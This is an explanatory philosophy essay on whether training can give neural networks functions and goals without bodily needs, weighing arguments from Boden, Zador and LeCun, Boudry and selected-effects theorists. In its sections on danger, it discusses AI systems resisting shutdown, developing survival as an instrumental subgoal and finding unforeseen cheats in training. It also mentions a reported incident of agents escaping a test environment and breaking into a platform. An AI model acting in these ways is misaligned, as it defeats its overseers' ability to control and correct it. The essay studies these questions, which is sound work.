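# Can training give a machine without bodily needs functions and goals of its own?

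## What are functions, goals and needs, and what does training do?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers through training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the network does well at some task, such as labelling photographs, playing a game or continuing a text. Such networks now write software and work through long tasks with little supervision, and many researchers worry that one could come to pursue aims that conflict with those of its makers.

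One reply to the worry about machines with aims of their own starts from biology. Animals want things because they need things. Their bodies fall apart unless they eat, breathe and keep warm. On this view, a computer program has no body to maintain, so it needs nothing and therefore wants nothing, and the worry is confused. But natural selection gave hearts and eyes their functions, and animals their goals, without anyone planning either. Training also keeps what works and changes what doesn't, which raises the question of whether it could do something similar for a network. The answer depends on what "function", "goal" and "need" mean, and everyday speech uses all three loosely.

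### Functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing noise, but only pumping is its function. Garson uses this common example in *Function and Teleology* to ask what separates a function from a mere effect. An effect can be useful without being a function. Noses hold up spectacles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists as a standard case of accidental utility. Heart sounds can even save a life when a doctor hears something wrong in them, but making those sounds is still not the heart's function. A part can also have a function that it rarely performs. Garson notes, using an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that most sperm never fertilise anything, though fertilisation is still their function.

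A part's function is what it is supposed to do, so failing to do it counts as a malfunction and not merely as different behaviour. When a diseased kidney filters blood badly, doctors say that something is wrong with it. A part can keep its function even after losing the ability to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete the hormone melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. "Supposed to" is not a moral judgement here, since a landmine that fails to explode has malfunctioned even if the failure is a good thing.

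Some philosophers use a less demanding notion of function. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of the larger system that an investigator wants to explain. On this view, a heart that can't circulate enough blood because of a hole in its inner wall lacks that function, rather than failing to perform it. The parts of a neural network plainly have functions in Cummins's sense, because researchers can work out what a given part contributes to the output. It is much less obvious that they have functions in the sense that allows for malfunction.

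A camera is judged by how well it takes pictures because its manufacturer made it for that purpose. Hearts have no manufacturer, but Darwin's theory of natural selection explained how organs could come to suit their tasks without a designer. Philosophers have since tried to explain purpose itself without one. On the selected-effects account, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured parts of its kind in the past. On the organizational account, it is the part's present contribution to a system that maintains itself and thereby the part.

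### Goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, treats having a function and having a goal as two different ways of being judged against a standard. A function belongs to a part, such as a heart, which pumps blood but does not pursue anything. A goal is an outcome at which a whole system directs its behaviour, and the behaviour succeeds or fails by whether it achieves that outcome. A fox that digs for a vole and finds nothing has failed, though every organ in its body may have worked perfectly. Writers often use the two words interchangeably. For example, 1000-Word Philosophy's introductory text *Teleological Explanations* (2025) refers to the heart's "goal or function of pumping blood". This is harmless in anatomy, but with neural networks it would let someone move from "this part does a job" to "this system wants something" without noticing the step.

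According to an old view, which Garson traces through the philosophy and cybernetics of the last century, an observer can recognize a goal-directed system by its persistence and plasticity. Persistence means that the system holds its course when something disturbs it, and plasticity means that it can reach the same result from different starting points and by different routes. For example, a heat-seeking missile turns when its target turns. The body keeps the blood at about 90 percent water, and if the kidneys fail to remove an excess, sweating may do it.

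But a ball in a bowl also reaches the bottom from wherever it starts, and a pendulum comes to rest however hard someone pushes it, yet nobody wants to say that either has a goal. The two marks also make failure hard to describe. A system can have a goal it never reaches, but an observer who relies on the two marks would then have little reason to name that outcome as its goal. Some philosophers therefore required the system to represent the outcome internally. Butlin looks instead to the kind of learning that produced the behaviour.

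Language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, have made this problem practical. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an observer can safely guess at a few basic drives in animals (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) and work out the rest from their behaviour, but that it is unclear which drives, if any, to assume in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accepts that talk of goals helps to predict behaviour, but finds behaviour alone too weak a guide and also examines the model's internal states. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports such internal states in models that write code. Certain components encode the next step of the program, and the same encoding can trigger that step in a different programming language, where the text is quite different.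 This is a kind of plasticity, at least for small sub-goals within a task that a user has set.

### Needs

"Need" has a broad use and a narrow one. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) distinguishes goal needs from welfare needs. A smoker's need for a match is a goal need, which lasts only as long as the smoker wants to light a cigarette. The need for a friend is a welfare need, because a person's life goes worse without friends, whatever their aims.

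In the first of these senses, anything with a goal also has needs. If a chess program has the goal of winning, it needs to protect its king. The reply from biology cannot rely on goal needs, because denying that a program has them would assume that it has no goals, which is the point in dispute. The reply relies on something closer to Colton's welfare needs, but stricter. Colton includes what a life needs to go well, while the reply includes only what a system must obtain or keep within limits to go on existing. Oxygen and a steady body temperature are needs in this strict sense, but new leather seats for a Ferrari, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, are not.

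A person can easily have a need without a matching goal, or a goal without a matching need. Peter Smith (2009), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, describes a child who needs zinc to stay healthy but has never heard of zinc and so cannot want it. He adds that a person may badly want an iPhone without needing one. These examples alone do not refute the reply from biology, which holds that having goals at all depends on having some needs, not that each goal serves a particular need. The person who wants the phone still has a living body with other needs.

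Engineers can also build something like needs into a machine. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes artificial agents with internal variables such as stored energy, heat and mechanical strain, each with a preferred range. The agent incurs a penalty when a variable leaves its range, and a separate setting determines how much weight this upkeep gets relative to success at the task. This formal separation is helpful because a robot could in principle do well at one while failing at the other. It is less clear whether a preferred range for battery charge is a need in the strict sense, since a robot with a flat battery stops moving but does not rot.

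### Two meanings of "genuine"

People who doubt that machines have goals often accept that machines behave as if they had them, but deny that the goals are "genuine". This denial can express two different doubts.

There may be no real standard of success, only a convenient way of talking. People say that water "seeks" its own level, but they could drop the word and lose nothing. Immanuel Kant held a similar view of living things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the purposes people see in nature are only apparent and reflect the limits of human understanding. They may still be useful in research. *Teleology and the Organism* (Gambarotto and Nahas, 2022) traces two traditions back to Kant. In one, talk of purpose is a tool for finding mechanical explanations, and in the other, organisms have a purposiveness of their own that biology should take seriously.

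The other doubt is whether the standard, if it is real, belongs to the system or is borrowed from its makers. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes the traditional contrast between artefacts, which get their purpose from outside, and organisms, which seem to have theirs from within. Philosophers make a similar distinction about meaning. Ink on a page means something only because people use it to mean something, whereas a thought seems to be about its object without outside help.

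Whether a function is real is a separate question from whether it is the object's own. A broken camera really is broken, and a passer-by who thinks otherwise is mistaken, even though the manufacturer set the standard by which it is broken. Terms like "observer-relative", which the philosopher John Searle contrasts with "intrinsic", can obscure this distinction. *Screwdriver Philosophy*, a discussion of Searle's account of technical objects, gives the mass of an electron as an example of an intrinsic feature, one that would exist if there were no minds. A screwdriver's function does depend on minds, but it does not follow that anyone can change it just by describing the screwdriver differently.

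The same goes for a network that plays chess. One critic may say that "it is trying to win" is shorthand for a lot of arithmetic. Another may accept that the network is trying to win but say that winning is the programmers' goal, which the network merely carries out. Evidence about what the network does, or what happens inside it, is relevant to the first criticism but may not address the second, which is about where the goal came from.

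### Training, step by step

A network turns an input into an output by simple arithmetic. The input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each point in a photograph. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to each sum. It passes the new numbers to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer gives the output, such as a label for the photograph. Changing the weights can change the label that the same photograph gets.

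Training usually starts from random weights, so the first outputs are useless. The training program feeds in an input, reads the output and computes a single number, the error, that measures how bad the output was. It then works out, for each weight, the slope of the error: how fast the error would rise if that weight went up a little. Each weight then moves a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

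A network with a single weight can illustrate gradient descent. Suppose the output is the weight times the input, the input is 2, and the correct output is 6. With a starting weight of 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. If the error is the square of the difference, it is 16. The slope of the error at this weight is −16, so raising the weight would lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Another step brings the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight ever closer to 3, where the error is zero. Large networks have billions of weights, but the same rule applies to each one, and a method called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

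When training ends, the weights stay as they are, and with them a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. This rule is the trained policy. (Engineers mostly use "policy" for systems that act, but any trained network has such a rule.)

What the network learns depends heavily on where the error comes from. In supervised learning, the feedback is the correct output for each input. Butlin's example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that assigns a photograph a probability for each of 1,000 categories. The training program then supplies the right label, say "panda", and shifts the weights so that "panda" becomes more likely for that image. AlexNet's output doesn't affect which photograph comes next from the training set.

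Next-word prediction works in nearly the same way, except that nobody has to label anything, because the text contains the answer. Given "The cat sat on the", a language model might assign "mat" a probability of 20 percent. If the text does continue with "mat", the update raises that probability. The model then predicts the following word from the real text, not from its own guess, so its outputs during this kind of training don't affect its next input. But when people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

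In reinforcement learning, outputs do affect later inputs, and the feedback is a score called reward. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen, with the game score as its reward. Nobody told DQN which way to push the joystick. It had to cope with the fact that a good move may earn nothing for a while and only put the player where points are available. DQN therefore estimates, for each move in each situation, how much reward will follow in the long run, and training corrects the estimate by this amount:

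reward now + discount × estimated value of the best next move − old estimate

Suppose a move earns no points but leads to a position whose best next move has an estimated value of 10. The discount, which makes later reward count for less, is 0.9, so the 10 counts as 9. If the old estimate for the move was 4, the correction is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, and the estimate goes up even though the move earned nothing. Over many games, such corrections work backward from a high score and raise the estimates for the early moves that made it possible.

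Today's language-model agents, which use a language model to operate computers and carry out tasks, go through more than one kind of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word on an enormous amount of text. They then usually train it on examples of good answers, which is supervised learning, and afterwards use reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's judgements of its answers or on automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

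Reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the network's weights, although the word suggests a treat that the network gets and enjoys. The network need not receive this number as an input, and the policy can run without it once training has stopped. Whether trained policies aim at reward is an open question. A policy trained on a game score might aim at the score, or at something that went along with a high score during training, such as reaching the right-hand edge of the screen. It might also have no aim at all.

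## Why do some people say that a system without needs has no goals?

Some philosophers and scientists think that no trained policy has an aim of its own, whatever reward shaped it, because a network has nothing to gain or lose. Most of them make the case briefly, in lectures and magazine articles, and leave some of the steps out. With the steps put back in, the argument looks like this:

1. A system has goals of its own only if something is at stake for it.
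2. Something is at stake for a system only if it must act to keep existing.
3. Trained networks do not have to act to keep existing. So they have no goals of their own.
4. Dangerous conduct, such as resisting shutdown or gathering resources, requires goals of one's own. So the danger of such conduct from trained networks is illusory.

Both conclusions follow from the premises, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise too.

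If a thermostat fails to warm a room, the people in the room are worse off, but the thermostat isn't. A cat that fails to keep warm may die. According to premise 2, the cat has something to lose because its body is always breaking down, and it has to keep eating, drinking and sheltering to stay alive. AlexNet, the image classifier, could mislabel every photograph of a panda and its weights would stay unchanged on the disk. A company may withdraw a chatbot that users dislike, so a chatbot does in a sense have to perform well to stay in service. The same is true of a model of toaster, and neither has to keep running to stay intact.

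The argument depends heavily on what "at stake" means. If it means only that the system can succeed or fail, then a chess program has something at stake in every game, and premise 2 looks false, since the program can lose without ceasing to exist. If it means that some outcomes are good or bad for the system itself, premise 2 is more plausible. But premise 1 then needs a defence, because it isn't obvious that a system can aim only at outcomes that are good or bad for it.

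People who conclude that machines want nothing give three reasons. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued in *Robot says* (2018) that computers have no needs, so nothing matters to them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI did not evolve, so it has no instinct to survive. Johannes Jaeger and Ezequiel Di Paolo have each argued that a living thing must keep rebuilding itself or die, and that this makes some outcomes good for it and others bad. By this argument, a trained network has no goals of its own because it does nothing to keep itself going, so no outcome is good or bad for it.

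Only the argument from self-maintenance uses premises 1 to 3 as they stand.

### The argument from caring

Boden helped to pioneer the first academic programme in cognitive science with AI, at the University of Sussex, and wrote her essay for the magazine Aeon. It opens with John Marcher, the central figure of Henry James's novella *The Beast in the Jungle*. Marcher believes that something sets him apart from other people, and learns at the end that nobody has ever really mattered to him. In this, Boden wrote, he differs from other humans but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters". Marcher is an awkward example for her purpose. He was helpful and considerate towards his companion for years without caring about her, so a great deal of purposeful behaviour can go on without the feeling that usually explains it. (He did care about his own fate, so he isn't a perfect stand-in for a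 machine.)

Margaret Boden argued in a Cambridge lecture in June 2018 that computers have no needs "and, therefore, no real goals either". According to the abstract, *Public Lecture by Professor Margaret Boden* (2018), people care about things because they have needs, which are widely shared. Their goals differ from person to person, but they accept a goal only in relation to their needs. *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary of the essay that grew out of the lecture, ties needs to biology. In this account, living creatures seek what they must have to survive, such as food, warmth and sleep, with the help of particular hormones and neurotransmitters, while machines get their goals from people and feel no satisfaction.

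Besides the needs in premise 2, Boden's lecture drew on the psychological needs that Abraham Maslow described, which include friendship and the respect of others. These are welfare needs in Colton's sense, and people can survive without meeting them. If such needs can ground goals, then having to act to stay alive isn't essential to having goals, and a defender of premise 2 can't use her argument as it stands.

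Her step from people to computers is also weak. Even if people accept goals only in relation to their needs, other things might have goals in some other way. A fox, for example, neither accepts nor rejects the goal of catching a vole. It hunts without considering whether hunting is worthwhile, yet few people would say it has no goals.

Perhaps goals require feeling rather than acceptance. Boden's obituary in The New York Times, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes her remark that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling". That may well be true of today's computers, but a system can direct its behaviour at an outcome, and succeed or fail, whether or not it feels anything. Bacteria swim towards sugar and probably feel nothing. People who ground goals in self-maintenance usually say that bacteria have goals, so they can't require feeling. The psychiatrist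 David Silbersweig also separated goals from feelings in a reply to Boden published by the Michael Dukakis Institute. He allowed that AI has goals and may eventually develop some by itself. He agreed that it lacks human emotions, and disputed only that it must always lack them.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, in *Moral zombies* (2021), makes a more careful argument from feeling and draws a narrower conclusion. She imagines creatures that act exactly like moral people but feel no pain, pleasure or guilt. She argues that they could not be moral agents, because she thinks one has to know what pain feels like to understand what it means to hurt someone. In her view, a robot that offers to carry heavy shopping is only following an instruction, because another person's aching arms give it no reason to help. Véliz denies that the robot desires anything, but her main claim is that algorithms can't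 act for moral reasons or be accountable for what they do. She describes them as having objectives, such as winning at chess, but denies that they can judge whether an objective is worth pursuing, so a system could fail her test for moral agency and still have a goal.

An early reply to Boden appeared on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities in August 2018. The blogger agreed that no computer then had anything like human motivation, but objected that she had not explained why human motives are special or why computers can't have them. If motives come from raw feelings, such as the pang of hunger, and those feelings help to cause behaviour, then they are part of the natural world and a machine might have them too. If the feelings don't help to cause behaviour, it is hard to see how they could move anyone to eat. Evolution must explain some motives, but others seem remote from the struggle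 to survive. Boden relied mostly on social life to explain the difference between people and computers. The blogger doubted that a child who somehow grew up alone would have no more motives than a computer, and pointed out that computers might talk to people. Anyone who answers that such talk isn't really social risks assuming what they set out to prove.

He himself suggested that people can imagine possible futures, decide that they like or detest them, and plan accordingly. This gives them motives that don't grow out of their present circumstances. He thought that computers couldn't do this, at least for now, because their states are not about anything. Boden could answer that imagination only supplies the options, and that only a creature that cares can like one of them. But she had not explained caring. His reply doesn't show that machines have motives, but it does expose a missing step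 between "people care because they have needs" and "only things with needs can have goals".

Inman Harvey, who works in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and robots, reached the same conclusion as Boden with a different argument. Harvey (2024), in the journal *Artificial Life*, divides AI techniques into those inspired by computation and those inspired by cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. He credits the cybernetic approach with today's deep learning, but he thinks that people have framed the problems of AI almost entirely in computational terms, as a matter of building tools for humans to use. He argues that these tools have no motivations of their own and that the robots "could not care less", so their users are to blame for any risks.

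Calling a system a tool describes what its developers were trying to build, which is not always what they got. The policy it learned depends on what happened in training, whatever the project is called. A system can also be dangerous when the blame lies elsewhere. A car whose brakes fail has no motives, and the fault may be entirely the mechanic's, but the car still endangers the people in its path.

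### The argument from origin

Zador and LeCun argue that people expect clever machines to seize power because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce, so the two seem to belong together. But intelligence is only the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave living things their goals by building instincts for survival and reproduction into even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

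Zador and LeCun think AI has the goals that people give it, but lacks the goal of survival and the wish to dominate that often accompanies that goal in animals.

People who say this cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone, though males of both species sometimes fight for the chance to mate. These cases support the claim that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to dominate others. They don't show that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive, because elephants and orangutans try to stay alive.

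A machine that didn't need to evolve a survival instinct could still have something like one, because evolution may not be the only source of a tendency to stay in operation. A language model learns from text by people who mostly want to go on living, and it could pick up some of their ways of acting. The tendency could also arise as an instrumental subgoal, which is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. A machine can't finish its task once someone has switched it off. Zador and LeCun also assume that people will succeed in giving machines the goals they intend, but Conscious Entities had noted a year earlier that learning systems are prone to finding cheats that nobody foresaw.

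A recent version of the argument, in Maarten Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, does extend to goals in general. He thinks the word "goal" has two meanings. An evolved creature's goals are a set of drives that hold in every situation and come with a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, whereas a program's goal is a narrow target, tied to a context, with no self involved. Boudry traces interests to a feedback loop in which genes become more common when their effects help them spread. In his view, a deployed language model has no such interests, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it "deceives" anyone.

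Mules are a reason to doubt that a system has goals only while the feedback loop that produced them is still running. Mules are almost always sterile, so a mule's behaviour can't affect how many descendants it leaves, but it still looks for water when it is thirsty because of selection among its ancestors. If past selection is enough to give the mule a goal, then the end of a language model's training doesn't by itself show that the model has no goals.

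Boudry could still say that training is the wrong kind of selection. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who holds that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that have to survive. Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025) describes the result as "responsive agency", meaning that current systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. Drexler therefore accepts that something like selection happens in training, but he thinks it favours good performance at tasks. That is a reason to doubt that networks have a drive to survive, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they have goals connected with those tasks.

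### Does danger require goals of one's own?

Premises 1 to 3 describe what a system must be like to have goals of its own. They don't establish which behaviour requires such goals, so premise 4 needs separate support. The word "own" makes this easy to miss. Even if all of a machine's goals come from its makers, those goals can still direct what it does. For example, a chess program captures pieces and guards its king, though nobody thinks that defeat would hurt it.

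Boden came close to granting this later in 2018, in the interview *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*. She said robots won't take over because they won't be intelligent enough and won't want to. But she added that in solving the problems people set them, they "might come up with solutions which don't suit us". Conscious Entities described a hypothetical case of this kind, a self-driving car that avoids collisions by forcing everyone else off the road. One of its readers recalled the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is like asking whether submarines can swim, and argued that a robot can still do harm even if people refuse to call its behaviour motivated.

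Others who deny that machines want anything also accept that machines could do harm. Boudry points out that a virus can do great damage without wanting to kill anyone, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. One of his readers thought he had still played down the danger, and cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Véliz accepts that her unfeeling creatures could threaten and attack people, and compares them to hurricanes, which do harm without being agents.

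A defender of premise 4 could answer that hurricanes and viruses don't scheme. To resist shutdown, a machine would have to get around repeated attempts to switch it off. That takes behaviour directed at an outcome, but it isn't clear why the outcome must matter to the machine. The abstract of AI-Humanity's talk *Desire homuncularism* offers one reason, that an AI indifferent to its goals seems more like a tool. The idea is appealing because people tend to give up tasks they don't care about. They do so because they get tired or bored, or would rather do something else, and a machine that feels nothing has none of these reasons to stop.

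A lack of needs might even make a machine more dangerous. According to *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?*, Daniel Dennett thought that a conscious machine without human vulnerability and mortality would be indifferent to human values. The paper denies that such a machine would have to be at odds with people.

Some of the people most afraid of AI don't rely on premise 4 either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would have aims incompatible with human survival. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reviewed the book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. By Fortnow's account, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI has no wants of its own but think people can reason about it as though it did. Fortnow questions that approach. Their dispute is about how well describing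 machines as having wants helps predict what they will do, and premises 1 to 3 don't settle it.

### Which premise would each theory of function deny?

Each theory of function includes an account of where standards of success come from. That account suggests which premise the theory's supporters should reject, although a theory of function doesn't by itself determine what has goals.

On the selected-effects account, the standards come from past selection. Someone who extends this idea to goals would deny premise 2, because the right history could give a system something to succeed or fail at even if it never has to act to stay in existence. (If "at stake" means that outcomes are good or bad for the system, the premise to deny is premise 1.)

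Cummins holds that a system's functions depend on what an investigator wants to explain, so a system can have functions even if nothing is at stake for it. A similar view of goals would contradict premise 1, but it would make it hard to call a goal the system's own.

The organizational account fits the argument much better, because on this account functions belong to systems that maintain themselves. Its supporters have reason to accept premises 1 and 2, and they could deny premise 3 only for a machine that had to maintain itself. If they think today's networks might resist shutdown, they have to deny premise 4.

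## Can selection during training give parts of a network functions?

The selected-effects account bases a heart's function on what earlier hearts did, regardless of what the animal needs now. It might therefore also apply to a neural network, if training kept some of the network's features because they worked.

### From Wright to Neander

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the first developed defence of this idea in 1973. He started from the fact that people often mention a function to explain why something is there. Hearts are for pumping blood, and that seems to be why animals have them, although the pumping comes after the heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright wanted one formula for organs and artefacts alike. A thing X has the function Z if:

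1. Z results from X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Blood circulates because the heart is there, and animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood. The heart also makes a throbbing noise, but that is not why animals have hearts, so the noise is only a side effect.

Christopher Boorse soon found a counterexample. A scientist notices a break in a hose that carries poisonous gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose. The break lets the gas escape, and it remains because the gas knocked out the only person who would have repaired it. Both of Wright's conditions hold, yet nobody thinks that the break is for releasing gas, or that it would be malfunctioning if dirt blocked it. The formula also has trouble with malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump fails condition 1, so it seems to have lost its function, though a doctor would say that it is failing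 to perform that function.

Wright later accepted a similar counterexample, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. The formula implies that the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him. Wright answered that the effect must also be a "virtue", which in natural selection means being adaptive.

Other philosophers dropped condition 1 and described the required history more exactly. On Ruth Millikan's 1984 account, a part has a function if it descends by copying from earlier parts that did something, and exists partly because they did it. The break in the hose isn't a copy of earlier breaks, so it has no function. Karen Neander's 1991 definition covers only physiology. She defines an organ's function as whatever organs of its type did to help the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, provided that this led natural selection to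 favour the genes for the organ.

Some ancestral animals had hearts that pumped better than others, and those animals left more offspring, who inherited the genes for such hearts. A heart in this line has the function of pumping even if it has never worked properly, because its function depends on this history rather than on whether it can pump now. Garson compares having a function with being someone's sibling or being an igneous rock. Each depends on how the thing came about, and examining the thing closely now may not reveal it.

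A trait can also lose a function. Emus descend from birds that flew, but their wings no longer have the function of flight. Several philosophers therefore base a trait's functions only on recent selection, including selection that maintains the trait by removing harmful mutations.

### Selection without copying

People can recognize traffic lights, although doing so never helped their distant ancestors. Changes in the brain during a lifetime seem to produce new functions, but synapses, the connections between brain cells, don't reproduce. In 2017 Garson proposed a generalized selected-effects theory to cover these functions. Under this theory, a thing's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more or last longer than others in a population.

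Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, illustrate this with a hypothetical rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. The rat gets food when it approaches something red but nothing when it tries to eat something blue. Its brain then keeps the connection from the "red" neuron and eliminates the other. Garson and Papineau hold that the surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding, because causing feeding is what led the brain to keep it.

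Justine Kingsbury had objected that this is sorting rather than selection. Someone who weighs two hypotheses and discards one has not bred a new generation of hypotheses. Garson and Papineau reply that the insistence on copying is arbitrary. People accept the selected-effects account because it explains both why a part is there and how it can malfunction, and a history in which one part outlasted another can explain both of these without any copying. (Millikan's theory has another way to reach such cases, through functions that a part derives from the mechanism that made it, and Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, notes that Garson concedes it might work.)

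If lasting longer is enough, though, stones could have functions. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but hardness isn't *for* resisting the waves, and a rock that erodes hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first answered that scattered rocks don't form a population, because the erosion of one doesn't affect the others. His critics then imagined rocks that do affect one another, by colliding in a rockfall or grinding together in a tumbler. Peter Schulte pointed out that even these rocks don't compete, since a hard rock gains nothing by wearing down its neighbour. In 2024 Garson adopted a version of this idea, requiring that the members of a population affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources, as two mice do when they run for the same food pellet. Boorse's leak also fails this test, because it doesn't compete with anything for resources.

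Requiring copying again wouldn't have ruled out such cases. Clay crystals may undergo a kind of natural selection as they grow and split, and one philosopher imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. The crystals and the smoothness of the bearings don't seem to have functions either.

Nicholas Shea gave learning a more direct role in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, where he treats learning from feedback as a source of function alongside natural selection. In his view, an outcome can become a system's function if the system produces it reliably in varied circumstances and feedback from producing it in the past made the system more likely to produce it again. A child who cries a certain way more often because that cry has brought a parent meets this condition without having to compete with other children.

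Garson requires a population because otherwise anything that happened to last would have a function. Shea requires feedback that depends on the outcome, because otherwise the outcome wouldn't explain why the behaviour continued. Shea's version is easier to apply to machines, because networks obviously learn from feedback, but it is much less obvious that they contain populations of rivals.

### A part that copies words

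Many language models contain a part called an induction head. It is a type of attention head, a part that lets a model use earlier words when it predicts the next one. Suppose a story introduces a woman called Tamsin Quill, and the name "Tamsin" appears again a page later. An earlier layer of the network has attached to each word information about the word before it, so the position of "Quill" contains information about "Tamsin". The induction head uses this information to find that position, and raises the probability that the next word is "Quill".

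Suppose the network gives "Quill" a probability of 1 percent without the head and 40 percent with it. Developers usually measure the error in next-word prediction as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right word. If the story continues with "Quill", the head reduces the error from about 4.6 to 0.9. A half-formed head that raised the probability only to 2 percent would still reduce the error to about 3.9, so gradient descent can strengthen the head gradually.

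Copying raises the error when the text continues differently. If the next word is "smiled", some of the extra probability for "Quill" comes from "smiled", which might fall from 10 percent to 6, raising the error by about 0.5. With these numbers, copying reduces the error on average if "Quill" follows "Tamsin" more than about one time in eight. Training could therefore strengthen the head even if the word it promotes is usually wrong, much as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs even though most never do.

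Training strengthened the head because the head makes a word more probable when that word followed the same text earlier. This effect is the head's selected function. The head may also contribute to loops in which a chatbot keeps repeating the same sentence. But the loops didn't lower the error during training, so they are a side effect, even if someone finds a use for them.

Suppose a storage fault changes some of the weights, and the head starts promoting the word two places after the match. On the selected-effects account, the head has malfunctioned, because it no longer does what explains its presence. A researcher who switches off a working head and sees the error rise has learned what the head contributes now, which is its function in Cummins's sense. To find its selected function, the researcher has to know whether training strengthened the head because of that contribution. Developers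 can save copies of a network at many points during training, so the evidence for its history may be much better than any biologists have for the history of the heart.

The head could also lose its old function, as the emu's wings did. If developers went on to train the model on text with no repetition, the head might survive for a while without doing anything useful.

After training, a company may copy the weights to thousands of computers. On Millikan's account, each copy of the head inherits the function, since it exists partly because the original head worked. This is harder to establish on Garson's theory. The head in a copied model has not outlasted any rivals itself, so it would have to get its function through reproduction. The company would have to have copied this model rather than others because of what the head does. This could easily be true, because companies tend to release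 the models that perform best, but it seems wrong for the head's function to depend on why the company copied the model. If the same storage fault damaged two identical copies, it would be strange to say that the head had malfunctioned in one and merely changed in the other.

All of this assumes that gradient descent counts as selection, although it adjusts one set of weights and doesn't choose between finished alternatives.

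Even if it does count, selection comes in degrees, as the philosopher John Matthewson has stressed. A mutation that stops cells from moving chloride properly causes cystic fibrosis, while a lack of nostril hair is a minor handicap. So natural selection has favoured both working chloride channels and hairy nostrils, but the channels much more strongly, and it isn't clear how much selection a function requires. The problem is worse in a network, because training adjusts nearly every weight at least a little. One answer is that any amount of selection is enough, and that people ignore the functions that hardly matter. This would give networks a huge number of functions, but it wouldn't turn every useful effect into one. Noses still wouldn't have the function of holding up spectacles, because they weren't selected for doing so.

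Critics also object that the same trait can help in one place and hurt in another. Dark wings hide a moth on a sooty tree but expose it on a clean one. An induction head likewise helps more with contracts and computer code, where exact phrases recur, than with a list of random words. It seems reasonable to include the circumstances in the function. The head's function would then be to copy in the kinds of text where copying lowered the error during training.

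### Using the account on real models

Most philosophers who apply the selected-effects account to AI do so to explain how a network's internal states could represent anything. They draw on teleosemantics, the theory that what a state represents depends on its function. The theory is attractive because it explains how a state can misrepresent something. Smoke is a sign of fire, but smoke without fire isn't an error. But if a brain state has the function of carrying information about edges in a visual scene, it misrepresents the scene when it occurs with no edge there.

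Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the lists of numbers inside a language model could be about dogs or uranium, apart from any meaning that users read into them. On their account, the lists must carry information about such things and have a history that gives them the function of carrying it. They think text can supply the information secondhand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

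A history of selection for truth is harder to find, because next-word prediction is scored only against the text. A model does well if it correctly predicts a false sentence. But developers often then train models with human feedback, in which people rank answers partly by whether they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so it fails at its own function when it gets the facts wrong. They don't claim that such a model has a mind or understands anything.

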